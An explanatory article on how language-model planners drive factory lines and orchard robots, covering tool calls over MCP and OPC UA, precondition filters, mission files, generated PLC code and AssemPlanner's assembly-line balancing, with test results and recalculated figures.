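# Language-model planners for robots in factories and on farms

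## From a written instruction to a moving machine

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that responds to text with text. Its response can be a sentence for a person to read or a request for another program to carry out. Engineers have used this to let people give written orders to production lines and field robots. In these systems, the planner is the language model together with its prompts and tools. It chooses which actions the machines should take, and in what order, from a list of skills, which are named operations that a machine can already perform, such as "load plate" or "drive to tree". Conventional control software then runs the motors to carry out each skill.

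### A factory order

*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes a small production line that sets wooden blocks on plates. The researchers, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, simulated the line, basing it on a real demonstration line. Six modules stand around a hexagonal conveyor: a plate dispenser, two assembly stations, an inspection station, a recycling station and a delivery point.

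Suppose an order asks for a plate with five identical blocks. The planner calls the dispenser's skill for placing an empty plate on the belt, then calls MovePlate until the plate reaches an assembly station, has the station load it, and calls Insert five times. It then calls Inspect at another station and Deliver to hand the finished product to a driverless vehicle. Each call has parameters, which for MovePlate include the edge of the hexagon, the direction of travel and the plate's number. The whole order takes at least 18 calls, and the fastest of the three designs that Köhle and colleagues compared finished it in 71 seconds on average, or about four seconds per call.

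Since a language model takes in text, some other program has to put the state of the line into words before each decision. In the block factory a tracking program records where every plate is, which stations hold one and how the inspections came out, and it places this record at the head of the prompt. Xia, Jazdi and Weyrich, in *An Architecture for Integrating Large Language Models with Digital Twins and Automation*, give the job to a digital twin, a simulation of a particular machine or plant that live data keep in step with the original. Their twin passes the current state up to the model as structured text and passes the model's commands down to the machines. (The block factory is only a simulation in this sense. It copies a real line, but no data from that line fed it during the tests.)

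### Below the planner

Plants usually divide control into layers that work on different time scales. The OPC Foundation's *ISA-95* page, which summarises a standard for connecting business software with plant control, gives business planning a time frame of months to days. Production software schedules jobs, dispatches work and tracks products over days down to seconds. Automatic control reacts in less than a second. The numbering of these layers is less settled than the layers themselves. The OPC Foundation puts controllers on level 2, while *Embedding the MLOps Lifecycle into OT Reference Models* (2025) puts them on level 1.

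A planner that picks skills every few seconds works on the shortest timescales that production software covers. It may replace that software. Köhle and colleagues liken one of their designs to a manufacturing execution system (the program that coordinates production on the shop floor) with a language model inside. The planner may also run alongside the existing software, which still selects the day's orders and assigns them to machines. On a site with several mobile machines, the corresponding program is the fleet manager, which assigns jobs and routes to all of them.

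The layer below is the programmable logic controller, or PLC, the industrial computer that runs a machine's fixed control program in short, regular cycles. In each cycle, or scan, the PLC records all its sensor inputs, runs its program from top to bottom on those recorded values, and then sets its outputs. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), a paper on verifying such programs, gives typical cycle times of 1 to 100 milliseconds. On a physical version of the block line, the PLC program behind MovePlate would start the belt, check on every scan whether a sensor has detected the plate at its destination, and stop the belt when it has. At this level, a robot arm or a vehicle has its own robot controller instead of a PLC.

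The last link is the motor drive, which feeds current to the motor and continually corrects it through three nested loops. The position loop sets a target for the speed loop, which sets one for the current loop. Nanotec's *Cycle times*, a page from a motor controller's manual, lists 1 millisecond for position, 250 microseconds for speed and 62.5 microseconds for current. Schneider Electric gives 250, 62.5 and 62.5 microseconds for one of its drives. A current loop with a 62.5-microsecond cycle makes 64,000 corrections in the four seconds between two of the planner's calls.

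All of these are closed loops, in which the results of each action are measured and used to decide the next one. In its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute NIST contrasts them with open loops, in which established settings control the output whatever happens. A planner can run in either kind of loop. The one in the block factory runs in a closed loop because it receives an updated description of the line before every decision.

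Safety functions stand apart from this chain. A safety function is one built to a stated reliability whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as an emergency stop. In chemical plants and refineries, as NIST describes them, a separate system with its own sensors, logic and actuators brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed threshold, and it is often independent of ordinary control, so that a fault in the one does not disable the other. The planner's pace alone rules it out for such work. A vehicle at walking speed covers more than five metres in four seconds. (The standards that govern safety functions come later.)

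### A farm order

*Leveraging LLMs for Mission Planning in Precision Agriculture* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2025) uses the example request "take pictures of yellow trees in the northern half of the farm". The planner, OpenAI's GPT-4o model from May 2024, receives the request and two files. One file lists the tasks the robot can perform and specifies the format a mission must have. The other describes the farm, including the GPS position, age and type of each tree.

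GPT-4o uses these to write the mission file as a behaviour tree, a branching set of actions and conditions for the robot to step through, such as driving to a point, taking a picture, and checking whether a tree's leaves are yellow. A checking program compares the file with the required format and, if it finds an error, returns the file to the model with the error message. In every case the researchers saw, one correction was enough. The file then goes to the robot, a four-wheeled Clearpath Husky with a small computer on board. Software on the robot checks the file again, confirms that the robot is ready for the mission, and breaks the mission into single tasks. A standard navigation program drives the robot to each point and steers it around obstacles. When the robot reaches a tree, the camera software reports whether the leaves are yellow, and the answer determines which branch of the mission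 the robot follows next.

The planner decides only once here, before the robot departs. Robots in orchards often have no network connection, so GPT-4o, which runs in a data centre, cannot revise a mission that is going badly. The mission is therefore open loop for the planner, although every layer on the robot is closed loop. If the robot has to adapt on the way, either the tree must already contain a condition for it or conventional code on the robot must handle it. Zuzuárregui and Carpin use conventional code to manage the battery, because the energy a robot uses between the rows varies too much to fix the route in advance.

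### Three roles for the model

The two orders show the model in different jobs, and the difference matters a good deal for oversight.

The most cautious use is to have the model write a program, either a sequence of skills or the PLC code itself, that people review before any machine runs it. The finished program behaves like any other control program, so the model's slowness no longer matters and an engineer can test the code before it reaches hardware. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) explains that a test of a PLC program has to fix the starting state, the sequence of inputs and the passage of time, because these programs contain timers and keep internal values from one scan to the next. A program can also run without error and still leave the workpiece in the wrong place, so *PLCWorld* (2026) connects model-written programs to a simulated plant. After each scan, the simulation advances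 according to the program's outputs and supplies the sensor readings for the next scan.

Alternatively, the model chooses skills while the machines run, as in the block factory, and no engineer sees each decision before it takes effect. This approach is attractive because the model could handle faults that no programmer listed beforehand, especially silent faults, in which a machine reports success although the physical effect did not occur. A fixed program would go on to the next step, whereas a planner that compares the report with the state of the line may notice that the plate has not moved and send it the other way round. Köhle and colleagues built their system to make decisions during operation, but they propose a more cautious alternative for real hardware, in which the agents would work out a sequence in simulation and an engineer would approve it before deployment.

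Finally, vision-language-action models can turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements of a robot arm, with no list of skills in between. Neither the block factory nor the orchard robot works this way. With direct motion, engineers lose the list of possible operations that they can write in advance for a planner that uses skills. The worst such a planner can do is call the wrong operation, or call the right one at the wrong moment or with the wrong parameters.

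The orchard system does not fit neatly into any of these roles. The model writes the whole mission beforehand, but the automatic check covers only the file's format, and Zuzuárregui and Carpin note that the robot carries out whatever mission it receives. A follow-up paper, *As You Wish* (2026), reports that the planner occasionally produced missions that did not match what the user had meant, and that the robot executed them.

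### Why factories and farms want this

Factories are interested in language-model planners mostly because changing conventional automation is expensive. Conventional automation suits repetitive work, and a plant that makes a million identical parts can spread the cost of programming over all of them. But many manufacturers now produce small batches of many variants, and each variant may need new control sequences. Xia and colleagues add that changing an automation system usually takes specialist knowledge that the factory may not have on site. If a planner could assemble new sequences from existing skills, the specialist would program each skill only once. Designers must choose how large to make each skill, since coarser skills leave the planner less room for error but also less freedom to rearrange the process. At the University of Stuttgart's model factory, Weyrich (2025), in *Towards autonomous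 system*, separates coarse skills such as "transport workpiece" from the fine functions beneath them, such as "move to", "load" and "dock". One model agent plans the process and others operate the modules.

Farms have different users from factories. *One For All* (2025), another paper on the orchard planner, describes users who have a specific goal, such as collecting soil samples or mapping an orchard, but no technical training. This work takes many hours of walking from tree to tree. A robot could save most of those hours, but only if the grower can tell it what to do without hiring a programmer for each new task.

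A farm is also, in most respects, a harder place to plan for than a factory. An industrial robot usually works in a fenced cell where engineers have measured the position of every station, the network is wired, and a plate on a conveyor can be in only a limited number of places. Engineers can therefore describe the entire state of the line to the planner and offer it only the skills that are physically possible at that moment. Orchard rows give some structure, but the ground, the weather and the trees change, the outcome of an action is uncertain, and there may be no network connection. There is often no fence either, and *As You Wish* points out that farm vehicles are potentially dangerous because of their size. A wrong plan in a fenced cell will most often ruin a workpiece or waste a few minutes, but a similar mistake with a tractor in an open field could hurt someone, and the planner may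 be out of reach when it happens.

### How mature the field is

The broadest survey so far is *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026), from a German engineering committee on industrial agents. It covers agents built on language models and similar large, general-purpose models. The reviewers found 2,341 distinct records in four databases, screened titles and abstracts with the help of a language model, read the remaining papers themselves, and kept 88 that describe a working application or case study.

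The review then rated each of the 88 systems on NASA's nine-step technology readiness scale. Sixty-six (75.0%) fell in the middle band, between laboratory validation and demonstration. Another 14 (15.9%) were at an earlier research stage, and only eight (9.1%) had reached the top band, which runs from a system prototype to operational use. Even this figure somewhat overstates the field's maturity, because the 88 papers also cover power grids, computer operations and circuit design, and only 19 concern production and manufacturing control. The 9.1% does not measure the share of production lines that language models direct.

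The purposes of these systems have changed too. Henkel and colleagues compared their collection with an earlier review of industrial software agents, most of which predate language models. Planning fell from 35.6% of all recorded purposes in the earlier review to 6.5% in the new collection, and scheduling fell from 15.3% to 4.8%. The largest purpose is now assistance to human users, at 30.9%, a category with no entries in the older review. Adding such a large category shrinks every other share, which explains part of the fall, but planning still makes up only about 9% when user assistance is excluded. The reviewers suspect that unreliable output has kept people from using language models for planning, though they also warn that the two collections differ in ways unrelated to the models.

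The limitations that the papers report fit this explanation. The most frequent is that results may not carry over from a simulation, a narrow benchmark or a single site to real operation, with 44 of 308 mentions. Hallucination (output with no basis in fact) and unstable behaviour from run to run have 33 mentions, as do poor or scarce data. Computing requirements and delay have 29. These counts cover only what authors chose to report, and a problem that few papers mention can still stop a deployment.

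Practice may be ahead of these numbers for two reasons. Henkel and colleagues caution that companies may not publish the systems they run, either to keep them confidential or because their engineers gain little from writing papers once a product works. The search also ended on 8 September 2025, so it leaves out more than a year of work. The block factory dates from that later period, but its designers had also tested it only in simulation.

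## How a plan becomes machine commands

The planners in the block factory and the orchard both produce text, which other software turns into motion. Engineers have tried four forms for the model's output: a request for a single skill, a file that describes a whole mission, a program for the PLC, and the robot's movements. The form largely determines how much a computer can check before any machine moves.

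### Skills as tool calls

A tool call is a structured request from a language model to run a skill or another program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for offering these skills and programs to language models as tools. A program called an MCP server publishes a list of tools, and the application that runs the model puts the list in the prompt. In the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, every tool has a unique name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which lists the parameters and their types in a machine-readable format.

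Many industrial machines use a different standard, OPC UA, through which they publish their data and callable functions. In OPC UA these functions are called methods. Köhle and colleagues joined the two standards in their block factory by giving each module an MCP server that offers the module's OPC UA methods as tools. The conveyor's method, MovePlate, moves a plate one step and takes five parameters. With illustrative values, the model's request would look like this:

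```
{"name": "move_plate",
 "arguments": {"edge": 0, "direction": "clockwise",
               "source": "inner", "destination": "inner",
               "plateID": 7}}
```

The source and destination are each either the inner belt, which carries plates between modules, or the outer belt, where a module can pick them up.

The MCP server can check this request against the schema and reject it if, say, the plate number is missing. It then looks up the address of the conveyor's OPC UA server and sends a call that names the object (the conveyor), the method and the five values in their fixed order. The OPC Foundation's *5.12.2 Call*, the part of the standard that covers this step, provides for further checks by the OPC UA server, which returns an error code if a value is missing, has the wrong data type or is outside the permitted range, or if the caller lacks permission to use the method. If the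 call passes, the method runs, and on a physical line the PLC would start the belt. The OPC UA server sends a status code and any output values back through the MCP server, and the model reads them as text before it chooses its next call.

The model never handles a network address or an OPC UA method directly. When engineers replace a module, they update its MCP server but don't need to change the planner's coordinating software.

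These checks concern the form of the call, so a call with plate number 7 passes even if the plan calls for plate 8. If the session between client and server ends while a method is running, the result is lost, regardless of what the machine has done. A planner that gets no answer to Insert cannot determine whether the station has placed the block, and repeating the call may place a second one. A client can also put several methods into one request, but the standard does not specify the order in which the server processes them. If a clamp must close before a drill starts, the planner has to send the two calls in separate requests and wait for the first to finish before sending the second.

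*Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff, 2025) reports a test of the path from MCP to OPC UA on real equipment in a Hamburg laboratory. The model, Claude Sonnet 4, had three tools: a lookup table for the spindle speed of a drill, the drilling station itself, and a mobile robot that carried workpieces. It completed all four test scenarios. In one, the workpiece started at another station, and the model added a transport step before drilling. The four scenarios show that the connection works, but with no repeat runs reported, they don't show how often it would fail.

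Their design also shows that automatic checks cover only some rules. A limit on one skill, such as a maximum drill diameter, can go into the skill's own code, which returns an error if the model exceeds it. A rule that links two skills, such as "may only be used after" another skill, appears only in the description, so the system relies on the model to follow it. In the drilling test, the model looked up the spindle speed and passed it to the drill as intended, though no code enforced this.

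One scenario gave the material as "stainless steel", but the table listed only "stainless". The lookup returned an error, and the model guessed correctly by retrying with the shorter name. With a less obvious name, a guess could select the wrong row, and the drill would probably accept the resulting speed because it would still be plausible.

Engineers can build more protection into the skill. *A Reference Model for Common Understanding of Capabilities and Skills in Manufacturing* (2022) proposes that an OPC UA skill run as a state machine, which has a fixed set of states and permits only certain changes between them. It also proposes an optional feasibility check, so the caller can find out beforehand whether the machine can carry out a complex skill.

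A planner can also change a machine's settings directly, without using skills. In *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025), the model has a dictionary of the machine's parameters and three general tools that read or change values on an OPC UA server. An operator can ask it to lower the temperature in one machine by 20% and start the cleaning operation in another. This works with any machine that supports OPC UA, and the researchers transferred it to a spray-coating machine already in service. Without skills to restrict what the model can set, any limit on the new temperature has to be in the machine's own program.

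Better descriptions should make planners less likely to misread a parameter. In April the OPC Foundation (2026) announced that it would convert more than 430 specifications, which standardise data for particular industries and devices, into formats that language models can search and query through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). This may help a planner find out what a value means, but it adds no check on the tool call itself. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but leaves the design of this step to the application's developers.

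### The Stuttgart production line

In *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents*, Xia, Jazdi and colleagues (2024) tested how often a model chooses the right command when planning for a physical modular line in their laboratory at the University of Stuttgart. The model returns a short text record with a reason and a command, and separate software passes the command to the machine without using MCP.

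The planner reacts to events. A program called the data observer watches the values on the line and, when one changes, uses fixed rules to write a sentence about it. The same change can need several sentences. For example, a bit that flips from 0 to 1 may be described as "motor on" for the software that handles a single device, as the start of a workpiece's transport one level up, and as the start of a logistics task for the production planner. Each sentence is logged with a time stamp.

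The manager agent, which plans the process, and the operator agents, which run the modules, each receive only the log entries that concern them. An operator agent's prompt also describes its role, the module's sensors and actuators, the functions it can call, and a standard operating procedure that gives the normal response to each situation. For example, when a sensor detects a carrier at the conveyor entrance, the expected command is `conveyor_1_run('forward', 13)`, which runs the belt forward for 13 seconds.

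Events can keep arriving while the model generates its answer. In *Incorporating Large Language Models into Production Systems for Enhanced Task Automation*, an earlier paper on the same line, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give typical response times of 0.1 to 1 second on a local server and 1 to 10 seconds in the cloud. They therefore call the model only when the line can pause or when nothing that happens during the wait would change the decision.

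The example prompt in that paper shows why typed tools are useful. Its operating procedure uses activate_conveyor, but its list of permitted actions has conveyor_belt_run instead. The list also lacks the procedure's commands for reading a workpiece's tag and releasing the workpiece. A model may well infer which function the writer meant, but with a typed list of tools, software would reject the wrong name at the first attempt and the engineer would find the mistake.

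To build the test, a person operated the line by hand while the software recorded the events and commands. This produced 100 cases, each with a complete prompt, the correct command and a reason for it. The operating procedure covered 68 of the cases. In the other 32, something unexpected happened and the model had to work out a response. Xia and colleagues tested each model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task.

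| Model | Routine cases, as supplied | Unexpected cases, as supplied | All cases, as supplied | All cases, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 41% | 81% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 3% | 37% | 96% |
| Qwen2-72B | 85% | 38% | 70% | 66% |
| Qwen2-7B | 63% | 69% | 65% | 97% |
| Mixtral (Mistral-7Bx8) | 34% | 19% | 29% | 45% |

GPT-4o made no mistakes on the routine cases, but an ordinary control program could handle those too. The reason to put a language model on a production line is to handle unexpected cases, and GPT-4o chose the correct command in only 13 of those 32. The much smaller Qwen2-7B was correct in 22. Both models are from 2024, and current ones would probably score higher.

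The scores in the last column mostly show how well the fine-tuned models had learned these particular answers, because Xia and colleagues trained them on the same fixed dataset that they used for testing. The models had therefore already seen the "unexpected" events during training. The researchers chose this approach because the machine repeats the same tasks most of the time, and they wanted to know whether a model could learn them. Fine-tuning did not always help. Qwen2-72B, which they had to train with a method that uses fewer computing resources, got slightly worse.

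Even a genuine 95% would be low for a machine. The five-block order in the block factory needs at least 18 calls. If each call independently had a 95% chance of being right and the planner could not correct mistakes, only about 40% of orders would be completed without an error (0.95 to the power of 18). A planner that can detect and correct its mistakes could do much better, but this test scores each decision separately and does not measure recovery. Xia and colleagues consider anything below 100% not fully reliable for direct control, and suggest using such a system as an assistant that proposes the next action for a person to approve.

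### A valid command that was wrong

*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral dissertation (Xia, 2026), includes one of the failures from this test. After a conveyor failed to move forward, the model returned `conveyor_1_run('reverse', 2)`, explaining that reversing might clear a jam. The correct answer was to alert the supervisor to a conveyor failure.

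The command would pass every check of its form, because the function exists, "reverse" is a permitted direction, and two seconds is a reasonable duration. But nobody yet knows why the belt has stopped. If the motor has failed, the command achieves nothing. If a workpiece has jammed, reversing might free it or wedge it more tightly. The explanation scored three out of five for plausibility. An experienced operator might try the same thing, but would probably look at the belt first.

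A model can also make the opposite mistake and do too little. In the earlier Stuttgart paper, Xia and colleagues give the example of a model that responds with wait(5) when the conveyor is on but a workpiece is not moving. The command runs without error but does not move the workpiece. Xia and colleagues therefore had people judge whether each command would resolve the incident. GPT-4o's commands passed in 88% of cases and Llama-3-8B's in 53%, in a test with more unexpected events than the later one.

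### Filtering by preconditions

Software can remove some wrong calls before the model ever sees them. A skill's preconditions are the facts that must hold before it can run. An inspection station cannot inspect a plate, for instance, until someone or something has loaded the plate into it. If pre(a) stands for the preconditions of skill a, and s for the current state of the line, the filter offers the model only the set

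A(s) = { a : pre(a) is true in s }.

In the block factory, a program compares the state of the line with the preconditions before each call to the model and removes the tools for operations that the machines could not carry out. In one situation that Köhle and colleagues show, three operations remained: loading the plate into the recycling station, moving it along the belt, and placing another plate on the conveyor. The filter enforces in software the kind of rule between skills that the Hamburg design could only state in a description.

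As the formula shows, preconditions depend only on the current state, so the filter can't block a call that is possible but unwise. Choosing well also depends on the goal, what the planner has already tried, and facts that no sensor reports. In one of the block factory's tests, every block at one assembly station was defective, and a planner kept sending the plate back and forth between assembly and inspection. The filter allowed every call because each one was possible.

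The filter would also let the reversing conveyor through, unless an engineer had added the precondition that the conveyor has no unexplained fault. That rule would be sensible, but the engineer has to think of it in advance, and with enough such rules the filter becomes the exhaustive list of faults that the language model was supposed to make unnecessary.

The filter also depends on accurate information. In the block factory it reads the state of the simulation, which contains the exact position of every plate. On a real line it would have to rely on sensors and the machines' status reports, so an undetected fault could leave an impossible call on the list or remove the one that is needed. The state can also change while the model is generating its answer, so the machine's controller has to check the preconditions again when the call arrives.

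### Mission files

A planner that will lose its network connection has to send the whole plan in one go. The orchard planner of Zuzuárregui and Carpin writes its mission in XML, a text format that labels each piece of data with a named tag. A schema specifies which tags may appear, how they nest and what they may contain. The schema follows IEEE 1872.1-2024, a standard for describing robot tasks. ChatGPT drafted the schema from the standard, and the researchers then added a list of the tasks their robot can perform and rules that require every mission to be structured as a behaviour tree, neither of which the standard supplies.

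Behaviour trees can express simple contingencies. A sequence node runs its branches in order and stops if one fails, and a fallback node tries its branches until one succeeds. An instruction to take a soil sample wherever a tree looks stressed becomes a sequence with a condition ("the tree looks stressed") followed by an action ("take a sample").

The language model specifies what the robot should do, but not how a particular robot does it. On the robot, programs built on ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software, convert each task in the XML file into a request to the navigation or camera software. Another type of robot would need its own conversion programs and list of tasks, but the mission format could stay the same.

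In several earlier systems, the language model described the robot's tasks in Python, a general-purpose programming language. A mission in XML cannot run by itself, and if it matches the schema, it contains only tasks from the list. A person can also read it before the robot leaves.

The schema check catches a misspelt task or a missing coordinate, but not a wrong coordinate. If the user asks for trees in the northern half of the farm, the model has to choose positions from the map file, and the check will accept a tree in the southern half because its coordinates have the same format. Mistakes of this kind were common, as the section on farm missions explains. A program could compare the chosen positions with a boundary line, but somebody would first have to state the user's request in a form the program can test.

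### Generated PLC code

When a machine will repeat the same sequence thousands of times, the language model can write its control program. The model receives a written specification and returns code, often in Structured Text, one of the standard languages for programmable logic controllers (PLCs). A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and the model can use the error message to try again.

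LLM4PLC, a system Fakih and colleagues presented in 2024, added model checking to this cycle. Model checking automatically checks every possible run of a system model for violations of a formal statement. LLM4PLC puts generated code through a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker, and uses the results to guide the next attempt. Together with better prompts and fine-tuning, this raised the rate of successful generation from 47% to 72%, and experts' rating of the code from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. Agents4PLC, published later the same year, divides planning, coding, debugging and verification among several agents, and sends faulty programs back for repair.

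A program that passes such a check can still be useless. If the formal statement is that the conveyor's motor never runs while a guard is open, a program that never starts the motor satisfies it. The engineer therefore needs a second statement, for example that every plate eventually reaches its destination. But whether a plate arrives also depends on the belt and the sensors. If the model checker assumes that the sensor may never send a signal, no program can pass. So the engineer has to add a description of how the conveyor behaves, and the proof holds only as far as that description is accurate.

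The formal statement can be wrong. If one language model writes both the code and the statement, both may reflect the same misreading of the specification, and the code will still pass the check. It helps to have a person write or at least review the statements, which are usually much shorter than the program.

Newer work has moved towards testing what the program does to the machine. *PLCWorld*, for example, does this with a simulated plant. Given the same starting state, inputs and timing, a finished PLC program behaves the same way every time, but a language model that chooses each step as the line runs may not.

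### Direct motion

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction directly into movement, without the list of skills or the program. Google DeepMind's RT-2, a simple example from 2023, divides each component of a movement, such as a sideways shift, a rotation or the opening of the gripper, into 256 steps. The model outputs a series of step numbers the same way it outputs words, and the robot converts them into a small movement. The camera then supplies a new image and the cycle repeats. Many later models instead produce a short stretch of smooth movement at a time.

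A model trained on many demonstrations is attractive for work that is hard to divide into skills with a few parameters, such as handling cables or reaching for fruit among leaves. A programmer would struggle to write down every way a cable can lie, but the model may cope with arrangements that nobody programmed.

When a model outputs movements directly instead of calling named operations, software can still reject numbers outside the permitted range, limit the arm's speed and keep it inside a fixed space. But a command to move two centimetres to the left does not show which part the robot is about to pick up, or whether it has misunderstood the instruction. A precondition filter cannot work either, because there is no list of operations for it to shorten. After an accident, an investigator would have images and a record of the arm's positions, but no call to check for a wrong parameter. Confidence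 in such a model has to come mainly from large numbers of trials, which may need repeating for a new part or different lighting.

Some designs put readable text back in. π0.5, which the company Physical Intelligence released in 2025, first generates a short description of the next subtask and then the movements for it. The description makes the robot easier for a supervisor to follow. But it is weaker evidence of what the robot will do than a tool call, because a tool call starts a known program, while a neural network still has to turn the description into motion and may do so badly.

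Engineers can also confine the vision-language-action model to a single skill. The planner calls Insert as before, the model guides the arm as it places the block, and a separate sensor measures whether the block is in position. The order of operations stays readable. The filter and the type checks still apply to every call, but not to the few seconds of movement inside the skill.

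## Planning an assembly line for a new product

Engineers had already set up the block factory and the Stuttgart line for their products before the planner received its first order. For a new product, someone first has to work out which operations it requires, in what order, and how long each one takes. They then have to assign the operations to stations, establish where the parts and tools will be, and program the robots. The line may also need new grippers or fixtures (the devices that hold a workpiece in place). Engineers call this work reconfiguring the line.

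*Digital Twin-based Smart Manufacturing* (2025) describes a system that reconfigures lines with a conventional optimiser. The paper uses the term "plan switch" for the easiest case, in which the equipment stays the same and only the assignment of operations changes. A language model can, at least in principle, carry out a plan switch without help, but it cannot install a new fixture.

*AssemPlanner* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that does all the planning needed to turn a sentence such as "assemble a pressure-reducing valve" into commands for the robot arms. The researchers built it at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen for a line made of interchangeable units.

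### How AssemPlanner makes a plan

AssemPlanner has three language-model agents, a map of the workshop, and a conventional program that turns the finished plan into robot commands. An agent called SchedAgent coordinates the rest in a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. The model writes down what information is still missing, sends a query to another part of the system, adds the answer to its prompt and starts again. For the valve, the cycle runs as follows:

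1. SchedAgent requests the assembly procedure from the knowledge agent.
2. It requests the time that each operation takes.
3. It sends the operations and times to the line-balancing agent, which divides them among the stations.
4. It requests the parts and tools for each operation from the knowledge agent.
5. It looks up their locations in the map, a "scene graph" that records which objects are on which shelves and in which rooms.
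6. It writes a list of subtasks, such as "pick the rubber ring tool from Shelf 2 in Room 2".

If the line-balancing agent reports that the line can't reach the required pace, SchedAgent goes back and plans again. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a closed loop, but the observations come from other programs and not from the machines. If a gripper drops a part during production, nothing in this cycle will notice. (Feedback from a running line is the subject of the next section.)

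The assembly procedure comes from the factory's own documents. A language model reads them in advance and extracts the parts, tools, operations and times, along with relations such as which operation follows which. The system stores these as a knowledge graph, a network in which each entry links to related ones. To answer a query, the knowledge agent searches for entries with a similar meaning and then adds their direct neighbours, because a question about the tools for an operation may match the entry for the operation but not the separate entry for the tool. With GPT-4, the agent answered at least 97.9% of the test questions correctly in every category. With the older GPT-3.5, it correctly answered only 75.7% of the questions about required parts and tools.

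AssemPlanner takes the procedure for assembling a new product from a process document, which someone still has to write and the model has to extract correctly. The update step, as Zhang and colleagues define it, merges new entries into the graph and deletes none, so an obsolete procedure would remain until someone removed it. Errors in the documents also carry over. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), agents built simulation models of a workshop from a written specification that turned out to contain a routing error. After the error was corrected, all nine models agreed to within 0.8%.

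In the last stage, fixed rules turn the subtasks into robot commands. They break each subtask into a start, an operation and an end, and match these to skills such as Press Fit or Screw. Further rules fill in the parameters, including position, tool and depth, from the product data and the two graphs. The program then writes out each skill as a series of short commands, such as move, grasp, move and release. The language model therefore never sets a pressing depth, but if it puts the wrong part in a subtask, the rules will carry that mistake into the robot commands.

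### Balancing the valve line

Line balancing means dividing the operations among stations so that none has much more work than the others. Every valve passes through all the stations, and each station works on a different valve at the same time, so the interval between finished valves, called the cycle time, equals the time the slowest station needs.

Assembling the valve takes 12 operations, each lasting between 58 and 147 seconds, for a total of 1,135 seconds. Some must be done in order. For example, operation 9 must follow operation 8, and operation 11 must follow both 9 and 10. Zhang and colleagues required a cycle time below 250 seconds. Four stations could do less than 1,000 seconds of work per cycle, so the line needs at least five.

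To find a division, the line-balancing agent proposes one, and a script works out the load on each station and checks the constraints. The agent then evaluates the result, writes a note on what to improve and tries again. After eight rounds, it reached a cycle time of 247 seconds. The usual measure of success is the balance rate, the share of the stations' time that they spend working:

balance rate = total operation time / (number of stations × cycle time) = 1,135 / (5 × 247) = 91.9%

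The other 8.1% is waiting, which comes to 100 seconds per valve, spread over the five stations.

Zhang and colleagues compared the agent with DQN, which trains a neural network by trial and error, and with four search methods that repeatedly modify candidate solutions (MBO, ZOA, ABC and IGA). They also asked GPT-4 to produce a division in a single attempt. The last column below gives the formula's result for the published cycle times and station counts.

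| Method | Rounds | Stations | Cycle time | Balance rate, as published | Balance rate, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 | 5 | 243 s | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| AssemPlanner's agent | 8 | 5 | 247 s | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| MBO | 10 | 5 | 247 s | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| ZOA | 161 | 5 | 247 s | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| ABC | 690 | 5 | 247 s | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4, single attempt | 1 | 5 | 249 s | 79.0% | 91.2% |
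| IGA | 200 | 6 | 234 s | 69.3% | 80.8% |

Two of the published balance rates, those for GPT-4 and IGA, do not match the formula. The results are averages over five runs, but averaging can't explain the GPT-4 rate. If every run used five stations, the average of the five balance rates could not be lower than the rate for the average cycle time. The 69.3% for IGA is what the formula gives for seven stations instead of six. The GPT-4 mismatch matters more, because Zhang and colleagues use that rate to argue that repeated reflection greatly improves the balance. In the reported figures, reflection shortened the cycle time by two seconds and reduced the number of tool changes from seven to six.

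The number of rounds is also a poor measure of speed. Each round of the agent's method involves calls to a language model, which typically take seconds, while a search method may finish a round in a tiny fraction of that time. Zhang and colleagues give no running times.

The problem is also very small. There are about 244 million ways to assign 12 operations to five stations (5 to the power of 12), and an ordinary computer could check them all. At least one is better than anything in the table:

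| Station | Operations | Load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 8 | 226 s |
| 2 | 9, 10 | 240 s |
| 3 | 2, 11 | 229 s |
| 4 | 12, 3, 4 | 223 s |
| 5 | 5, 6, 7 | 217 s |

This division follows the required order and has a cycle time of 240 seconds and a balance rate of 94.6%, though the test's tool-change rules might forbid it. The practical difference is minor, since a 240-second cycle produces 15 valves an hour and the line from GPT-4's single attempt would produce about 14.5.

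The agent's advantage is convenience. Zhang and colleagues point out that search methods need an expert to encode the problem and tune the settings, and that DQN needs a carefully designed reward. Their agent takes the constraints and goals in ordinary language.

### Correct steps and correct plans

To test the whole system, Zhang and colleagues had it plan the assembly of 19 types of connector. The plans contained 419 subtasks, or about 22 per product, and three industrial experts judged them by majority vote. The researchers varied the number of worked examples in the prompt.

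The last column applies the earlier calculation for the block factory's 18 calls to plans of 22 subtasks, again treating errors as independent.

| Worked examples | Correct subtasks | Completely correct plans | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.89% | 26.32% (5 of 19) | 4% |
| One | 93.81% | 63.16% (12 of 19) | 25% |
| Two | 97.22% | 68.42% (13 of 19) | 54% |

Almost a third of the plans contained a mistake, even with an accuracy of 97.22%. A factory needs a fully correct plan to assemble a connector, so the relevant measure is how many plans have no mistakes.

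The plans did better than independent errors would predict, so the errors cluster in certain products. With two examples, the roughly 12 wrong subtasks fell in six plans. This could help a factory, since engineers might correct the plans for a few difficult products by hand and let the system plan the rest. But they would need to recognise the difficult products beforehand, and Zhang and colleagues don't report what the six had in common.

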